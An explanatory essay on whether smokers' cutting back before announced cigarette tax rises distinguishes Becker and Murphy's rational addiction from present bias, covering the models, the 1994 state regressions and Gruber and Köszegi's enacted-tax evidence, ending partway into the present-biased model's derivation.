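# Why cutting back before a price rise does not distinguish rational addiction from present bias

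## Rational addiction and present bias: the two models

Rational addiction is an economic theory of why people consume habit-forming goods such as cigarettes and alcohol. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes a smoker who knows that each cigarette will strengthen her craving and harm her later, weighs those effects against the pleasure, and smokes because the pleasure is worth more to her. The theory became standard in economics largely because smokers seem to cut back after learning of a price rise but before it takes effect, which smokers who ignored the future would have no reason to do.

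Looking ahead does not guarantee sticking to a plan, however. A smoker may foresee the damage, resolve to quit next month, and find next month that she would rather wait. One explanation is present bias, the extra weight people put on whatever is happening now. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and found that a present-biased smoker also cuts back before an announced price rise, as long as the good is addictive enough. Cutting back early is therefore evidence that smokers consider the future, but it does not show whether they are present-biased. The answer affects how heavily a government should tax cigarettes and how an economist or a computer program should infer what people value from what they buy.

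### The addictive stock

Studies of harmful addictions usually find reinforcement and tolerance. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads a person to consume more later. Tolerance means that the more a person has consumed in the past, the less a given amount satisfies her.

Economists represent both with one quantity, the addictive stock, which adds up past consumption and lets old consumption fade. In Gruber and Köszegi's version it evolves as

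S(t+1) = (1 − d)(S(t) + a(t)),

where a(t) is the amount smoked in period t, S(t) is the stock the smoker brings into that period, and d is the share that wears off between one period and the next. Take d = 0.5 and a person who starts from nothing and smokes 10 cigarettes every period. Her stock runs 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and creeps up towards 10. If she then stops, it halves each period. (Becker and Murphy work in continuous time and also let a person spend money to change how fast the stock wears off, but the idea is the same.)

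A larger stock lowers the smoker's well-being directly. It also raises the extra pleasure she gets from one more cigarette, which is the craving. Call the strength of this craving effect r. For someone who looks ahead, craving need not lead to more smoking, because the harm may grow faster than the stock does, and that gives her a reason to hold back. Let h measure how much more each further unit of stock hurts than the one before. Gruber and Köszegi take a simple (quadratic) form of utility and a constant price, and show that far from the end of the smoker's horizon her consumption follows a straight line, a(t) = λS(t) + μ. The slope λ is positive exactly when

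r > h · βδ(1 − d)² / (1 − δ(1 − d)²).

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, the weight on next period relative to this one, and β measures present bias, with β = 1 meaning none. When λ is positive, smoking more in this period raises smoking in the next. Economists call this adjacent complementarity. Becker and Murphy base their definition of addiction on it, calling a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now makes her consume more later.

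Under this condition, more impatient people become prone to addiction at lower values of r. With d = 0.5 and δ = 1, a person without present bias becomes prone to addiction once r exceeds a third of h. With β = 0.7, the threshold drops to about 0.23 of h. For someone who gives the future no weight, any craving is enough. All of these people can become addicts, so the existence of addiction does not by itself favour any of the models.

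### What "rational" assumes

Becker and Murphy use "rationality" to mean following a consistent plan to maximise utility over time, and they argue that even strong addictions usually fit that description. Gruber and Köszegi point out that it contains two assumptions. The first, foresight, is that the smoker takes into account how today's cigarette will affect her later wants and well-being. The second, time consistency, is that she will still want to follow her plan later unless she has learned something new.

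Becker and Murphy argued chiefly against the model of a myopic addict, which earlier economists had used to explain habits. Past consumption increases this addict's present craving, and she ignores future consequences. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head in the United States had fallen by 34 percent eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. Smokers indifferent to distant disease would hardly have cut back that much. Becker and Murphy also proposed the response to anticipated price changes as a major way to tell rational addiction from myopia.

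Both arguments are good evidence against myopia but do not bear on time consistency, since a person who foresees the harm and has trouble keeping her resolutions would also smoke less on learning that smoking kills. O’Donoghue and Rabin (2001) make the point more generally in *Risky Behavior among Youths*. In every behavioural model they know of, people respond to costs and benefits, so the finding that teenagers smoke less when cigarettes cost more cannot favour the strict rational-choice model.

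Becker and Murphy mention work by Thomas Schelling and others in which rival personalities within a person compete for control. The personality that wants to quit smoking enrols in a course to stop while it is in control. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's own model has a single plan covering present and future, and they present this as a real difference between the approaches. But they intended the price test to distinguish their model from myopia.

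The two models differ in whether the smoker's preferences are consistent over time, not in how much she cares about the future. Becker and Murphy deliberately use a weak notion of rationality that allows very heavy discounting, and as the discount rate rises without limit, their consumer becomes myopic. A rational addict may care very little about next year, but she cannot change her mind about it merely because it has arrived.

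### Two ways of weighting the future

Whether a person changes her mind in this way depends on the shape of her discounting. Write U(t) for her well-being in period t. A person who discounts exponentially chooses, at time t, to make

U(t) + δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + δ³U(t+3) + …

as large as she can, where δ usually lies between 0 and 1. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before it, however near or far the pair may be. Her trade-off between Tuesday and Wednesday is the same on the previous Friday as on Tuesday morning, so she has no reason to revise a plan. Among rules whose weights depend only on how far off a period is, exponential discounting is the only one with this property.

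Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a different rule to study saving, borrowing it from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak of how one generation cares about the next. He called it quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U(t) + β[δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + δ³U(t+3) + …], with β below 1.

The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the values Laibson used for illustration, they are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so the weight drops sharply between now and the next period and barely falls after that. This makes the person's preferences time-inconsistent. Today, she gives the later of two neighbouring future periods δ times the weight of the earlier one. Once the earlier period becomes the present, she gives the later one only βδ times its weight, so she favours the present more than she had wanted to.

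The rule was motivated by experiments in which people discount steeply over short delays and mildly over long ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite a 1994 study by Green, Fry and Myerson, which asked twelve undergraduates how much money now would be worth as much to them as $1,000 later. They estimate from the study's graph that the median answers were about $625 for a delay of one year, $350 for five years and $100 for twenty-five. These figures imply a discount rate of 60 percent over the first year, 16 percent a year over the next four and 6 percent a year after that. The sample is tiny, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that trade-offs between sums of money are a doubtful guide to trade-offs between pleasures. They add that dozens of other studies find the same declining pattern.

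### A plan and its reversal

Suppose that a cigarette gives pleasure worth 8 immediately and causes harm worth 10 one period later. A smoker with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 considers one evening whether to smoke the next day. Both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.7, gets 5.6 − 7 = −1.4, and resolves not to smoke. The next day, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the harm is still in the future and counts as 7. Smoking is now worth 8 − 7 = 1, so she smokes, even though she has learned nothing new and neither her tastes nor the harm has changed.

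The same cigarette looks different to people who discount in other ways.

| Smoker | Value judged one period ahead | Value at the moment of choice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 1 | −2 | −2 | Abstains, as planned |
| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | Smokes, as planned |
| Present-biased, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | −1.4 | 1 | Smokes, against her plan |
| Myopic, no weight on the future | 0 | 8 | Smokes, having made no plan |

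The impatient exponential smoker and the present-biased smoker place the same value on a cigarette when it is in front of them. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each had wanted the day before, as well as seeing them smoke.

### Naive and sophisticated smokers

A present-biased smoker's response to her problem depends on whether she foresees it. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), compare two extremes. A naive person believes her future self will share her present preferences, while a sophisticated person knows exactly how biased her future self will be. In the example, the naive smoker goes to bed expecting to abstain, takes no precautions, and smokes. The sophisticated smoker expects to smoke but wishes she would not, so she would give up as much as 1.4 units of well-being that evening to put tomorrow's cigarette out of reach. Neither exponential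 smoker would give up any well-being for this, because one will abstain regardless and the other wants the cigarette.

Most people presumably fall somewhere in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2001 chapter allows for this by letting a person overestimate her future β. In this example, a smoker expects to resist if she believes her future β will be above 0.8. If she believes it will be 0.85, she forecasts a net gain from smoking of 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 and expects to resist, but if her true β is 0.7, she will smoke.

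With an addictive good, such beliefs matter even when no precaution is available, because the harm from today's cigarette depends on how many will follow it. In a two-day example along O'Donoghue and Rabin's lines, smoking is worth 8 today and 9 tomorrow, the harm arrives the day after that, and again β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The first cigarette does harm of 10, and a second adds 12. The smoker will smoke tomorrow whatever she does today, because 9 exceeds even 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. If she is sophisticated, she knows this and sees that smoking today would bring her total to two. The added harm, discounted to 8.4, exceeds the pleasure of 8, so she abstains today. If she is naive, she expects to abstain tomorrow and counts today's cigarette as her only one. Its discounted harm is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than 8, so she smokes.

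If the harms are swapped, so that the first cigarette does 12 units of harm and the second adds 10, the sophisticated smoker expects to do most of the damage tomorrow anyway, so she smokes today. The naive smoker abstains today. Self-knowledge can therefore restrain a smoker or discourage her from trying to abstain, and *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, another paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin, reports the same ambiguity for addictive products. Gruber and Köszegi use a model in which the two types behave much alike, and they work out only the sophisticated case in detail.

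### What data could settle

Economists say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data of that kind would fix its value, under stated assumptions. Suppose an observer watches the present-biased smoker choose, thousands of times, whether to accept various harms one period later in return for various pleasures now. The observer will learn that she weights next period's harm at 0.7. That number is the product βδ, so β = 0.7 with δ = 1 fits her choices as well as β = 1 with δ = 0.7. More choices of this kind will not separate the two descriptions, because both predict the same choices. The data therefore identify βδ but not β or δ individually.

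Choices involving harm two periods away would help separate β from δ, since the weight on that harm is βδ². For a harm of 10, the present-biased smoker accepts only if the pleasure exceeds 7, while the exponential smoker accepts if it exceeds 4.9. With enough choices of both kinds, the observer could determine β and δ separately. If the observer can measure these cut-offs only to within 3 units either way, however, the 2.1-unit gap between the smokers is too small to detect. Measuring the same kind of choice more precisely would solve this problem, whereas in the earlier case it would not have helped and the observer needed another kind of data.

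If cigarettes are addictive enough, both time-consistent and present-biased smokers cut back before a price rise, so measuring the direction of that response more precisely cannot tell them apart. The size of the response to price changes at different distances in the future depends separately on present bias (β) and long-run discounting (δ). Comparing these responses could in principle reveal both parameters, but Gruber and Köszegi found their estimates too imprecise to do so.

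Evidence, including the results of price tests, distinguishes the two models to the extent that it is likely if smokers are time consistent and unlikely if they are present-biased, or the reverse. Smoking itself does not distinguish them, and neither does smoking less after bad news about health. A broken resolution to quit distinguishes them better, but a time-consistent smoker may also break one after discovering how hard quitting is.

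## 1994 to 2001: the tests showing that smokers look ahead

The test that Becker and Murphy had proposed required price changes that smokers could see coming. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, compared cigarette sales and prices across the American states from 1955 to 1985 and concluded that people smoke less when next year's price is going to be higher. Later studies of cigarettes, alcohol and coffee used the same method, and most had similar results. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) described serious faults in the method and replaced it with a better test, which also showed that smokers look ahead.

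### The 1994 regression

A stripped-down version of the model shows where the regression comes from. Suppose that last year's smoking is the whole of the addictive stock. Write C(t) for consumption in year t and P(t) for the price, and let the smoker's utility in year t be

aC(t) − ½kC(t)² + rC(t)C(t−1) − ½hC(t−1)² − P(t)C(t).

The numbers a and k describe the pleasure of smoking and how quickly it tails off, while r (craving) and h (the growth of harm) are as before. This year's consumption enters utility twice, once now and once next year as the stock. A time-consistent smoker who plans ahead therefore chooses C(t) so that

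a − kC(t) + rC(t−1) − P(t) + δ[rC(t+1) − hC(t)] = 0.

Rearranging gives

C(t) = constant + θC(t−1) + δθC(t+1) − φP(t),

with θ = r/(k + δh) and φ = 1/(k + δh). Craving links each year to the next, so a smoker who expects to smoke heavily next year has a reason to smoke more now, and one who expects to cut down has a reason to start early. A myopic smoker leaves out everything in the square brackets. Last year's smoking still affects her, but the coefficient on next year's consumption is zero.

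To test whether smokers look ahead, Becker and colleagues estimated how this year's consumption depends on next year's. Regressing one directly on the other would not reveal foresight, because a myopic smoker who smokes more this year will crave more next year and smoke more then too, so the two would move together even though she never thinks ahead. Becker and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, a variable that shifts next year's consumption without being a result of this year's, and they used next year's price. If smoking this year falls when next year's price is higher, and nothing else connects the two, smokers must have expected the rise and acted on it.

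Gruber and Köszegi reprint one set of the 1994 estimates, from 1,415 observations of a state in a year. The coefficient on last year's consumption is 0.418, with a standard error of 0.047, and the coefficient on next year's is 0.135, with a standard error of 0.055. An extra pack last year thus goes with about 0.4 of a pack more this year, and an extra pack next year with a little over a tenth of a pack more this year. The second effect is much the smaller, but it is nearly two and a half standard errors from the zero that myopia predicts. (In the equation above, the ratio of the two coefficients is the discount factor δ, though reading it off in this way raises difficulties of its own.)

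Becker and colleagues also reported that smoking responds almost twice as much to a price change in the long run as in the short run. They concluded that a rise in the federal cigarette tax will bring in considerably less extra revenue in the long run than it does at first. This gap is weak evidence of foresight, though it is sometimes offered as further support for rational addiction. Habit alone produces nearly all of it, because a myopic smoker who cuts down this year will also crave less next year. Solving the equation with the estimates above gives a long-run response 1.8 times the first-year response. If the coefficient on next year's consumption is set to zero and the coefficient on last year's stays at 0.418, the ratio is still 1.7. The evidence for foresight in the 1994 study therefore depends on the coefficient on next year's consumption, and hence on next year's price.

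### Why next year's price can mislead

Smokers can respond to next year's price only if they have some idea what it will be. Most of the variation in cigarette prices within a state comes from changes in the state's own cigarette tax, and Gruber and Köszegi checked legislative histories to find when each change became law. Legislatures enacted only 8 of the 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect, and all 8 were later steps in a series of rises passed together. In 80 cases, the tax took effect in the same month as the vote or the month after. A smoker who adjusted to next year's price would usually have had to predict what her state legislature would do.

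The 1994 study also measured cigarette sales rather than smoking. Its figures count cigarettes when they leave wholesalers for shops, which is when the state collects the tax. A smoker who expects a higher price may want to smoke less but buy more, to stock up at the lower price. This matters less over a full year, because cigarettes go stale. But smokers are likely to know about a rise only when it is close, which is also when they are likely to stockpile. This makes it hard to find a rise that smokers foresee but don't stockpile for.

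Slow trends can look like foresight in the data. Suppose smoking is going out of fashion in a state while the price of cigarettes is slowly rising. In the later years, consumption is below the state's average and the next year's price is above its average, so the regression will link the two even if no smoker has thought about next year. The 1994 regression allowed for a fixed level of smoking in each state and a national level in each year, but neither removes a trend specific to one state. There are also reasons to expect such trends. Gruber and Köszegi cite work by Mark Showalter showing that a tobacco company with few competitors, whose customers are not very sensitive to price, will raise its price when demand declines. A state government that wants revenue might do the same with its tax. The fall in smoking would then cause the later price rise, the reverse of the causation assumed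 in the test. In many other fields, researchers treat an apparent effect of a future policy on a present outcome as a sign that their regression is wrong.

To see how much this mattered, Gruber and Köszegi repeated the analysis with data extended to 1997. They first reproduced the original pattern, with coefficients of 0.502 on last year's consumption and 0.183 on next year's. They then regressed consumption directly on last year's, this year's and next year's prices, and then on taxes instead. Taxes are the better measure because a company can change its price in response to demand within the year, but only a legislature can change the tax. Finally, they either gave each state its own straight-line trend or looked only at year-to-year changes. The table gives the estimated effect of an extra cent next year (in 1967 money) on packs sold per head this year, with standard errors in brackets.

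| Treatment of differences between states | Next year's price | Next year's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level for each state | −0.965 (0.259) | −0.630 (0.367) |
| Fixed level and a trend for each state | −0.218 (0.200) | +0.420 (0.267) |
| Year-to-year changes | −0.032 (0.107) | +0.282 (0.139) |

Only the top left figure gives clear support for foresight. With trends or year-to-year changes, the effect of next year's price shrinks to almost nothing and the effect of next year's tax changes sign. In the original years, 1955 to 1985, the coefficient on next year's tax was positive even without these adjustments. The standard errors are smaller in the lower rows, so lack of precision does not explain the difference. The adjustments also preserved the ordinary relation between taxes and smoking, with the effect of the current tax at −2.96, −2.83 and −2.89 in the three versions. Gruber and Köszegi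 show that the 1994 finding depends on an assumption about state trends that nobody had good reason to make. They do not claim that the adjustments settle the matter, because neither can separate true foresight from legislatures reacting to last year's smoking.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, applied the standard regression to milk and found that milk, too, appeared to be rationally addictive. Milk is not addictive, so something else must be able to produce the result. One possible cause is that national or regional consumption of almost anything changes slowly, so this year's figure resembles both last year's and next year's. If an instrument is even slightly contaminated by demand, the estimates will reflect that resemblance. The milk result does not prove that the cigarette result is spurious, since cigarettes are addictive. But it does make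 passing the test much weaker evidence that a good is rationally addictive.

Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017) raised a different problem, which lies in the equation itself. The equation relates smoking in each year to smoking in the years before and after, so it has two kinds of solution. With the 1994 estimates, a disturbance shrinks to 0.44 of its size each year in the first kind and grows roughly sevenfold in the second. A smoker who plans well follows the first, but the equation contains both, and the paper's simulations suggest that this combination can seriously distort the estimates. The problem would remain even if the data recorded each person's smoking accurately. *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes* (Kaestner and Callison, 2018) lists both papers among those that show how fragile the evidence from this regression is.

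Kaestner and Callison used a test that did not involve future consumption. They reasoned that a smoker who looks ahead weighs damage to her health and later cravings along with the price of a cigarette, so smokers who differ in these respects should respond differently to the same tax rise. They compared smoking before and after 38 state tax increases of at least 50 cents, mostly using survey data from 2001 to 2010. As their model predicted, people without health insurance or a recent flu shot, whom they took to care more about the present, responded more strongly. But people in good health responded no differently from others, and people with high incomes responded more than people with low incomes, the opposite of what the model predicted.

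Kaestner and Callison also examined how soon smokers light up in the morning, a common measure of addiction. After a one-dollar tax rise, the share of remaining smokers who had their first cigarette within 15 minutes of waking fell by 1.9 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the most addicted respond most, as foresight would imply. It could also mean that the remaining smokers had cut down, which myopic smokers would do as well. They describe their results as generally supportive of foresight, which seems fair for the results on insurance and flu shots. However, their model has a single discount rate, and skipping a flu shot is as much a sign of present bias as of steady impatience.

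### Taxes enacted but not yet in force

Gruber and Köszegi kept the original question, whether people smoke less before a price rise, but looked for rises that smokers could have known about. A higher cigarette tax often takes effect some months after the legislature votes for it. Until then, cigarettes cost the same, but anyone who follows the news can learn that the price will soon go up. Between 1973 and 1996, 68 state tax increases left at least one full month between the month of the vote and the month the tax took effect. The longest gap was seven months. For increases that came in several steps, Gruber and Köszegi used only the first.

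They collected monthly sales figures for 1982 to 1996, from the same series that the 1994 study had used. They also used data from birth certificates. Since 1989, federal birth records have included whether the mother smoked during pregnancy and how much, along with her state of residence. With about 4 million births a year, the records covered an average of about 5,300 women per state each month, enough to track smoking month by month. These data ran to 1996 and covered most states, but California, Indiana and South Dakota did not supply the smoking information in any year.

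The regression for smoking in state s and month m was

SMOK(s,m) = constant + b · EFFECT(s,m) + g · ENACT(s,m) + month effect + state effect + error.

EFFECT is the tax rate in force, and ENACT is the rate most recently passed by the legislature. They differ only between a vote and the date the new rate begins. Suppose a legislature votes in March to raise the tax from 20 to 45 cents in July. From April to June, EFFECT is still 20 cents while ENACT is 45, so g measures any unusual change in smoking during those months. If smokers were myopic, they would change nothing before July, and g would be zero. Gruber and Köszegi left out the months of the vote and the tax increase, March and July in this example, because either event could have come at any point in the month. Their fullest version also included the tax in force two months earlier, to allow for smokers who adjust slowly.

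This design avoids many of the problems of the annual regression. Smokers do not have to guess what a legislature will do. A slow decline in smoking can only slightly distort a comparison over a few months, and a legislature is very unlikely to set its tax in response to how much people smoked the month before. Gruber and Köszegi still applied the checks that the 1994 results had failed to their own results.

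For the check on differences, they took average smoking over the whole waiting period and subtracted smoking in the month before the vote. They compared the result with two-month changes in smoking at times when the legislature had passed no increase. Subtracting each month from the next would not have worked because the enacted rate jumps only once, so the second and third months of a waiting period would have counted as months without a change.

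The estimates below give the effect of one extra dollar of enacted tax (in 1982 money) on smoking and cigarette sales before the tax takes effect. Smoking is measured in cigarettes a day per woman giving birth, and sales in packs a month per person.

| Version | Smoking, 1989–1996 | Sales, 1982–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| State and month effects | −0.344 (0.142) | +2.307 (1.066) |
| With a trend for each state | −0.271 (0.117) | +2.195 (1.061) |
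| Differences | −0.299 (0.130) | +2.486 (1.608) |

In all three versions, women smoked less after a tax rise became law but before it took effect, and each estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. By the first estimate, a 10-cent rise would lower smoking in that period by 0.034 cigarettes a day per woman, which is 1.8 percent of the average of 1.92 across smokers and non-smokers.

The effects of the enacted rate, the current rate and the rate two months earlier add up to −0.68, and half of this response comes before the tax is in force. In the version with state trends, the immediate effect of the tax is almost nil, at −0.035, and the rest of the response comes later. But the standard error of that estimate is 0.177, so it doesn't rule out a substantial immediate effect or establish that smokers respond more to the announcement of a tax than to its arrival. The data show that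 smoking fell early, but the exact timing of the rest of the fall is quite uncertain.

Sales, by contrast, rose before a tax increase, dropped sharply when it took effect and then partly recovered, as one would expect if people were hoarding. In November 1988, California announced that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January 1989. Sales were 6.68 packs per head in November and 8.71 in December, and then fell to around 6 over the next few months. In ten of the twelve largest recent increases, the state also taxed the stock that retailers already held. This removed shops' reason to buy stock before the rise and sell it afterwards, which could otherwise have produced the same pattern.

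Hoarding is itself a kind of foresight, as Gruber and Köszegi note. It suggests that many buyers knew about the coming tax and acted on it, rather than first learning of it at the till. But it is not evidence about addiction, because a person who gave no thought to how today's cigarettes would affect tomorrow's craving could still see that buying in December was cheaper than buying in January. Only the figures for smoking bear on whether people take their future cravings into account. The sales figures also show that the older data were badly suited to the purpose, since a researcher who relied on them month by month would have found the wrong sign.

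### Early price rises and changed answers

Shops or tobacco companies might have raised prices as soon as a tax became law, in which case women would have been reacting to a price they already paid, not looking ahead. Monthly prices by state did not exist, so Gruber and Köszegi used a quarterly survey of the price of a carton of Winston cigarettes in selected cities. Alaska passed a 70-cent increase at the end of May 1997, to begin in October, and the price of a pack rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth. Michigan passed a 50-cent increase at the end of 1993, to begin the following May, and the price rose by 5 cents up to the second quarter of 1994 and 50 cents in the third. Showalter had also found no sign of early pricing in annual data. The hoarding is perhaps better evidence than prices from a handful of cities, since people would have had no reason to stock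 up if the price had already risen.

It is harder to be sure that the women smoked less. Some pregnant women hide their smoking because they know doctors disapprove, though this would not matter if the same share hid it every month. On birth certificates, 16.2 percent of mothers reported smoking, close to the 16.6 percent who said in a 1991 national health survey that they had smoked throughout pregnancy. Birth certificates therefore do not seem to produce unusually low figures, but both figures are self-reported, so their agreement does not show that either is right. The more serious possibility is that a tax vote brings anti-smoking publicity, which makes women less willing to admit to smoking.

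Gruber and Köszegi searched the main Boston newspapers around two Massachusetts tax rises, in 1992 and 1996, and found no anti-smoking advertising in the months between the vote and the tax. They also added a variable to the differenced regression to mark whether a tax rise of any size was pending. If publicity about the vote explained the result, this variable should have captured the effect. It was not significant, and the estimated effect of the size of the tax did not change.

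The second check provides only limited evidence. Adding the variable raised the standard error by about half, from 0.130 to roughly 0.195, so the estimate of −0.299 is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. The data could not clearly separate the effect of having a tax rise on the way from the effect of its size. Gruber and Köszegi also concede that larger tax rises may bring proportionately more publicity, in which case the check would not detect publicity's effect. They call both checks casual. The results could still reflect a change in reporting, or a real drop in smoking caused by publicity rather than price, though there is no positive evidence for either.

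Many states also passed laws against smoking in workplaces, restaurants and other public places in the same period. If legislatures tended to pass these laws together with tax increases, the estimated effect of the tax could include the effect of the laws. Controlling for the laws made little difference to the results.

### Women giving birth as a sample

Women who had just had a baby smoked less than adults in general and were less sensitive to price. Among them, 16.2 percent smoked, compared with 23 percent of adults, and those who did smoked about 12 cigarettes a day, compared with almost 19 for all adult smokers. A 10 percent rise in price lowered their smoking by about 3.5 percent and total sales by about 8 percent. Gruber and Köszegi suggest that women who still smoke at the end of pregnancy may be the ones who care least about cost.

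Pregnant smokers could show more foresight than other smokers, or less. A pregnant woman has an unusually strong reason to stop, and news of a coming tax may have moved forward a decision she was about to make. But anyone still smoking shortly before giving birth has already resisted a good deal of advice about the future. Chaloupka (1991), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated demand separately for different groups and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones. If that is right, foresight should be relatively hard to find among mothers, and finding it there makes it more likely that older smokers have it too. But Chaloupka's comparison belongs to the same line of annual rational-addiction tests that later proved fragile, so it is weak evidence here.

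It is also unclear which months the answers describe. The birth certificate asks about smoking during pregnancy, and Gruber and Köszegi assume that women answer for the month of the birth. Their comparison with the 1991 survey partly supports this assumption, because 20.6 percent of women in that survey had smoked at some point in pregnancy and only 16.6 percent had smoked throughout. If some women were describing the whole pregnancy, a tax vote in the seventh month would have had little effect on their answers, and the true early response would be larger than the estimate. The estimate would also be too low if people had followed the debate and started cutting down before the vote.

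The number of tax rises limits the study's precision more than the number of women does. The regression uses more than 4,300 combinations of state and month, built from tens of millions of births, but only the months when a tax rise was pending can show how people behave before one. From 1989 to 1996, 28 tax rises were pending for at least one full month, 23 of them for only one or two months, and some were in states without data on smoking. A couple of dozen episodes are enough to show that smoking tended to fall before a tax rise, and the estimate held up when Gruber and Köszegi handled trends differently. But they are too few to show precisely how the size of the fall depended on the time left before the tax rise.

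Even so, this is far better evidence than the annual regressions provided, and it counts strongly against myopia in this group of women. Its implications for smokers in general are less certain, though the hoarding suggests that smokers commonly paid attention to future prices.

None of this was evidence that smokers are time-consistent. The 1994 study, most of those that followed it and the enacted-tax study tested the hypothesis that the future has no effect on present smoking. No test of future prices had yet compared a time-consistent smoker with a present-biased one. Gruber and Köszegi made that comparison in the second half of their article, where they worked out what a present-biased smoker would do on learning that the price is about to rise.

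## 2000 to 2001: why a present-biased smoker also cuts back before a price rise

Gruber and Köszegi changed only how the smoker in Becker and Murphy's model weights the future. They then worked out how time-consistent, naive and sophisticated smokers would each respond to news of a price rise.

All three smokers have a reason to cut back before the price rises, because smoking less this period reduces their craving next period, when cigarettes will cost more. This applies to a smoker with present bias as long as she cares somewhat about the future, which she does whenever β is above zero.

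### The smoker's utility

The utility function is a fuller version of the one behind the 1994 regression. In period t the smoker gets

U(t) = g·a(t) − ½k·a(t)² + r·a(t)S(t) − e·S(t) − ½h·S(t)² + y − p(t)a(t).

Here g is the pleasure of the first cigarette and k is how quickly that pleasure tails off. As before, r is the strength of craving and h is the growth of harm, while e is the harm done by the first unit of stock. The last two terms, her income y minus her spending on cigarettes at price p(t), give the money she has left for everything else. The stock again follows S(t+1) = (1 − d)(S(t) + a(t)).

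This smoker spends her whole income each period. Gruber and Köszegi defend this simplification by arguing that Becker and Murphy hold the value of extra wealth fixed when they analyse price changes, which has much the same effect, and that the poorer people who are most likely to smoke save little anyway. They also assume that a higher cigarette price does not make the smoker noticeably poorer overall. The model requires utility to be strictly concave in smoking and the stock, which here means that hk must exceed r².

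Two quantities do most of the work in what follows. One is the immediate gain from an extra cigarette, pleasure minus price:

M(t) = g − k·a(t) + r·S(t) − p(t).

The other is the harm that an extra unit of stock does within the period:

N(t) = e + h·S(t) − r·a(t).

The last term of N(t) matters most for the argument. A bigger stock makes each cigarette more enjoyable, so the stock hurts a person less in a period when she smokes a lot. When she smokes little, she has the damage and the craving without much enjoyment.

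### How each smoker decides

A time-consistent smoker chooses so that

M(t) = δ(1 − d)[M(t+1) + N(t+1)].

To see why, suppose she smokes one more cigarette today and 1 − d fewer next period. The extra cigarette adds 1 − d to next period's stock, and the later cut offsets this, so her stock is unchanged from the period after next onwards. She gains M(t) today. Next period she loses the enjoyment of the cigarettes she gives up and carries the larger stock for that one period. If she has chosen well, the gain equals the discounted loss, since otherwise she could do better by making the swap or its reverse.

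A naive smoker uses the same reasoning, but everything in the future gets the extra weight β:

M(t) = βδ(1 − d)[M(t+1) + N(t+1)].

The quantities on the right are the ones she plans for next period. She wrongly expects that from then on she will act like a time-consistent person with the same tastes.

The sophisticated smoker can't use the swap, because she knows that next period she will not make the cut that today's self has in mind. Gruber and Köszegi treat her as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against one another. Each self does the best it can, given what later selves will actually do. Her condition is

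M(t) = δ(1 − d)[(1 + (1 − β)λ)M(t+1) + βN(t+1)],

where λ is, as before, the amount by which one more unit of stock raises her smoking.

An extra unit of stock next period does harm N(t+1) at once, which today's self weights by β. Some of the stock also survives and does harm in later periods. Next period's self smokes until the immediate gain from a further cigarette, M(t+1), equals β times its long-run harm, so M(t+1) already includes the β that today's self applies to later harm. The extra stock also makes next period's self smoke λ more cigarettes. Today's self values the pleasure of each at only βM(t+1) but the later harm at the full M(t+1), so each makes her worse off by (1 − β)M(t+1). If β is 1, this last loss disappears and all three conditions are the same.

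### The straight-line rule

To solve the model, Gruber and Köszegi start from the smoker's last period and work backwards. In the last period there is no future to protect, so she smokes until M is zero, which gives a = (g − p + rS)/k. That is a straight line in the stock with slope r/k. The same is true one period earlier, though with a different slope, and so on back. Gruber and Köszegi prove that, for β of at least one half, the slope of the sophisticated smoker's line settles down far from the end of her life. Her rule is then a(t) = λS(t) + μ, with λ given by

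1 + λ = (r + k)/m, where m = k + δ(1 − d)²[(1 + (1 − β)λ)(r − kλ) + β(h − rλ)].

Since λ appears on both sides, one finds it by trying a value, computing the right-hand side and repeating. Setting β to 1 gives the time-consistent smoker's λ. For given tastes and a given δ, λ is smallest for the time-consistent smoker and largest for the naive smoker, and the sophisticated smoker's λ lies between theirs or equals one of them. A badly hooked naive smoker still believes she will behave well from next period on, so nothing holds back her craving, whereas a sophisticated smoker who knows how bad her situation is has some reason to restrain herself.

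The price enters the formula for μ but not the one for λ, so a price rise moves the whole line down without changing its slope. When a smoker learns of a coming rise, her past smoking has already set her stock, so the change in her smoking at that moment equals the change in μ.

### Why a later price rise lowers smoking now

Suppose a smoker hears that cigarettes will cost more from next period. She knows that she will smoke less then, which shrinks the term r·a in N(t+1). Each unit of stock then hurts more, because a strong craving is useful only if she is about to smoke heavily. She would therefore like to reach the price rise with a smaller stock, which requires smoking less now. Gruber and Köszegi call this the "make quitting easier" effect.

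There is also a pull in the opposite direction. Cigarettes are still cheap today, and the swap described above lets her take advantage of this. With d = 0.5, she can smoke one more cigarette today and half a cigarette less next period and end up with the same stock afterwards. If the price is going up by a dollar, each such swap saves her 50 cents that it would not have saved before. (This is about when she smokes, not about stocking up.)

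Both pulls appear in an equation that links μ in one period to μ in the next. For time-consistent and sophisticated smokers it is

μ(t) = constant − [p(t) − z·p(t+1)]/m + q·μ(t+1).

Write D for δ(1 − d), the discounted share of the stock that survives one period. Then

z = D(1 + (1 − β)λ) and q = D[βr + k(1 + (1 − β)λ)]/m.

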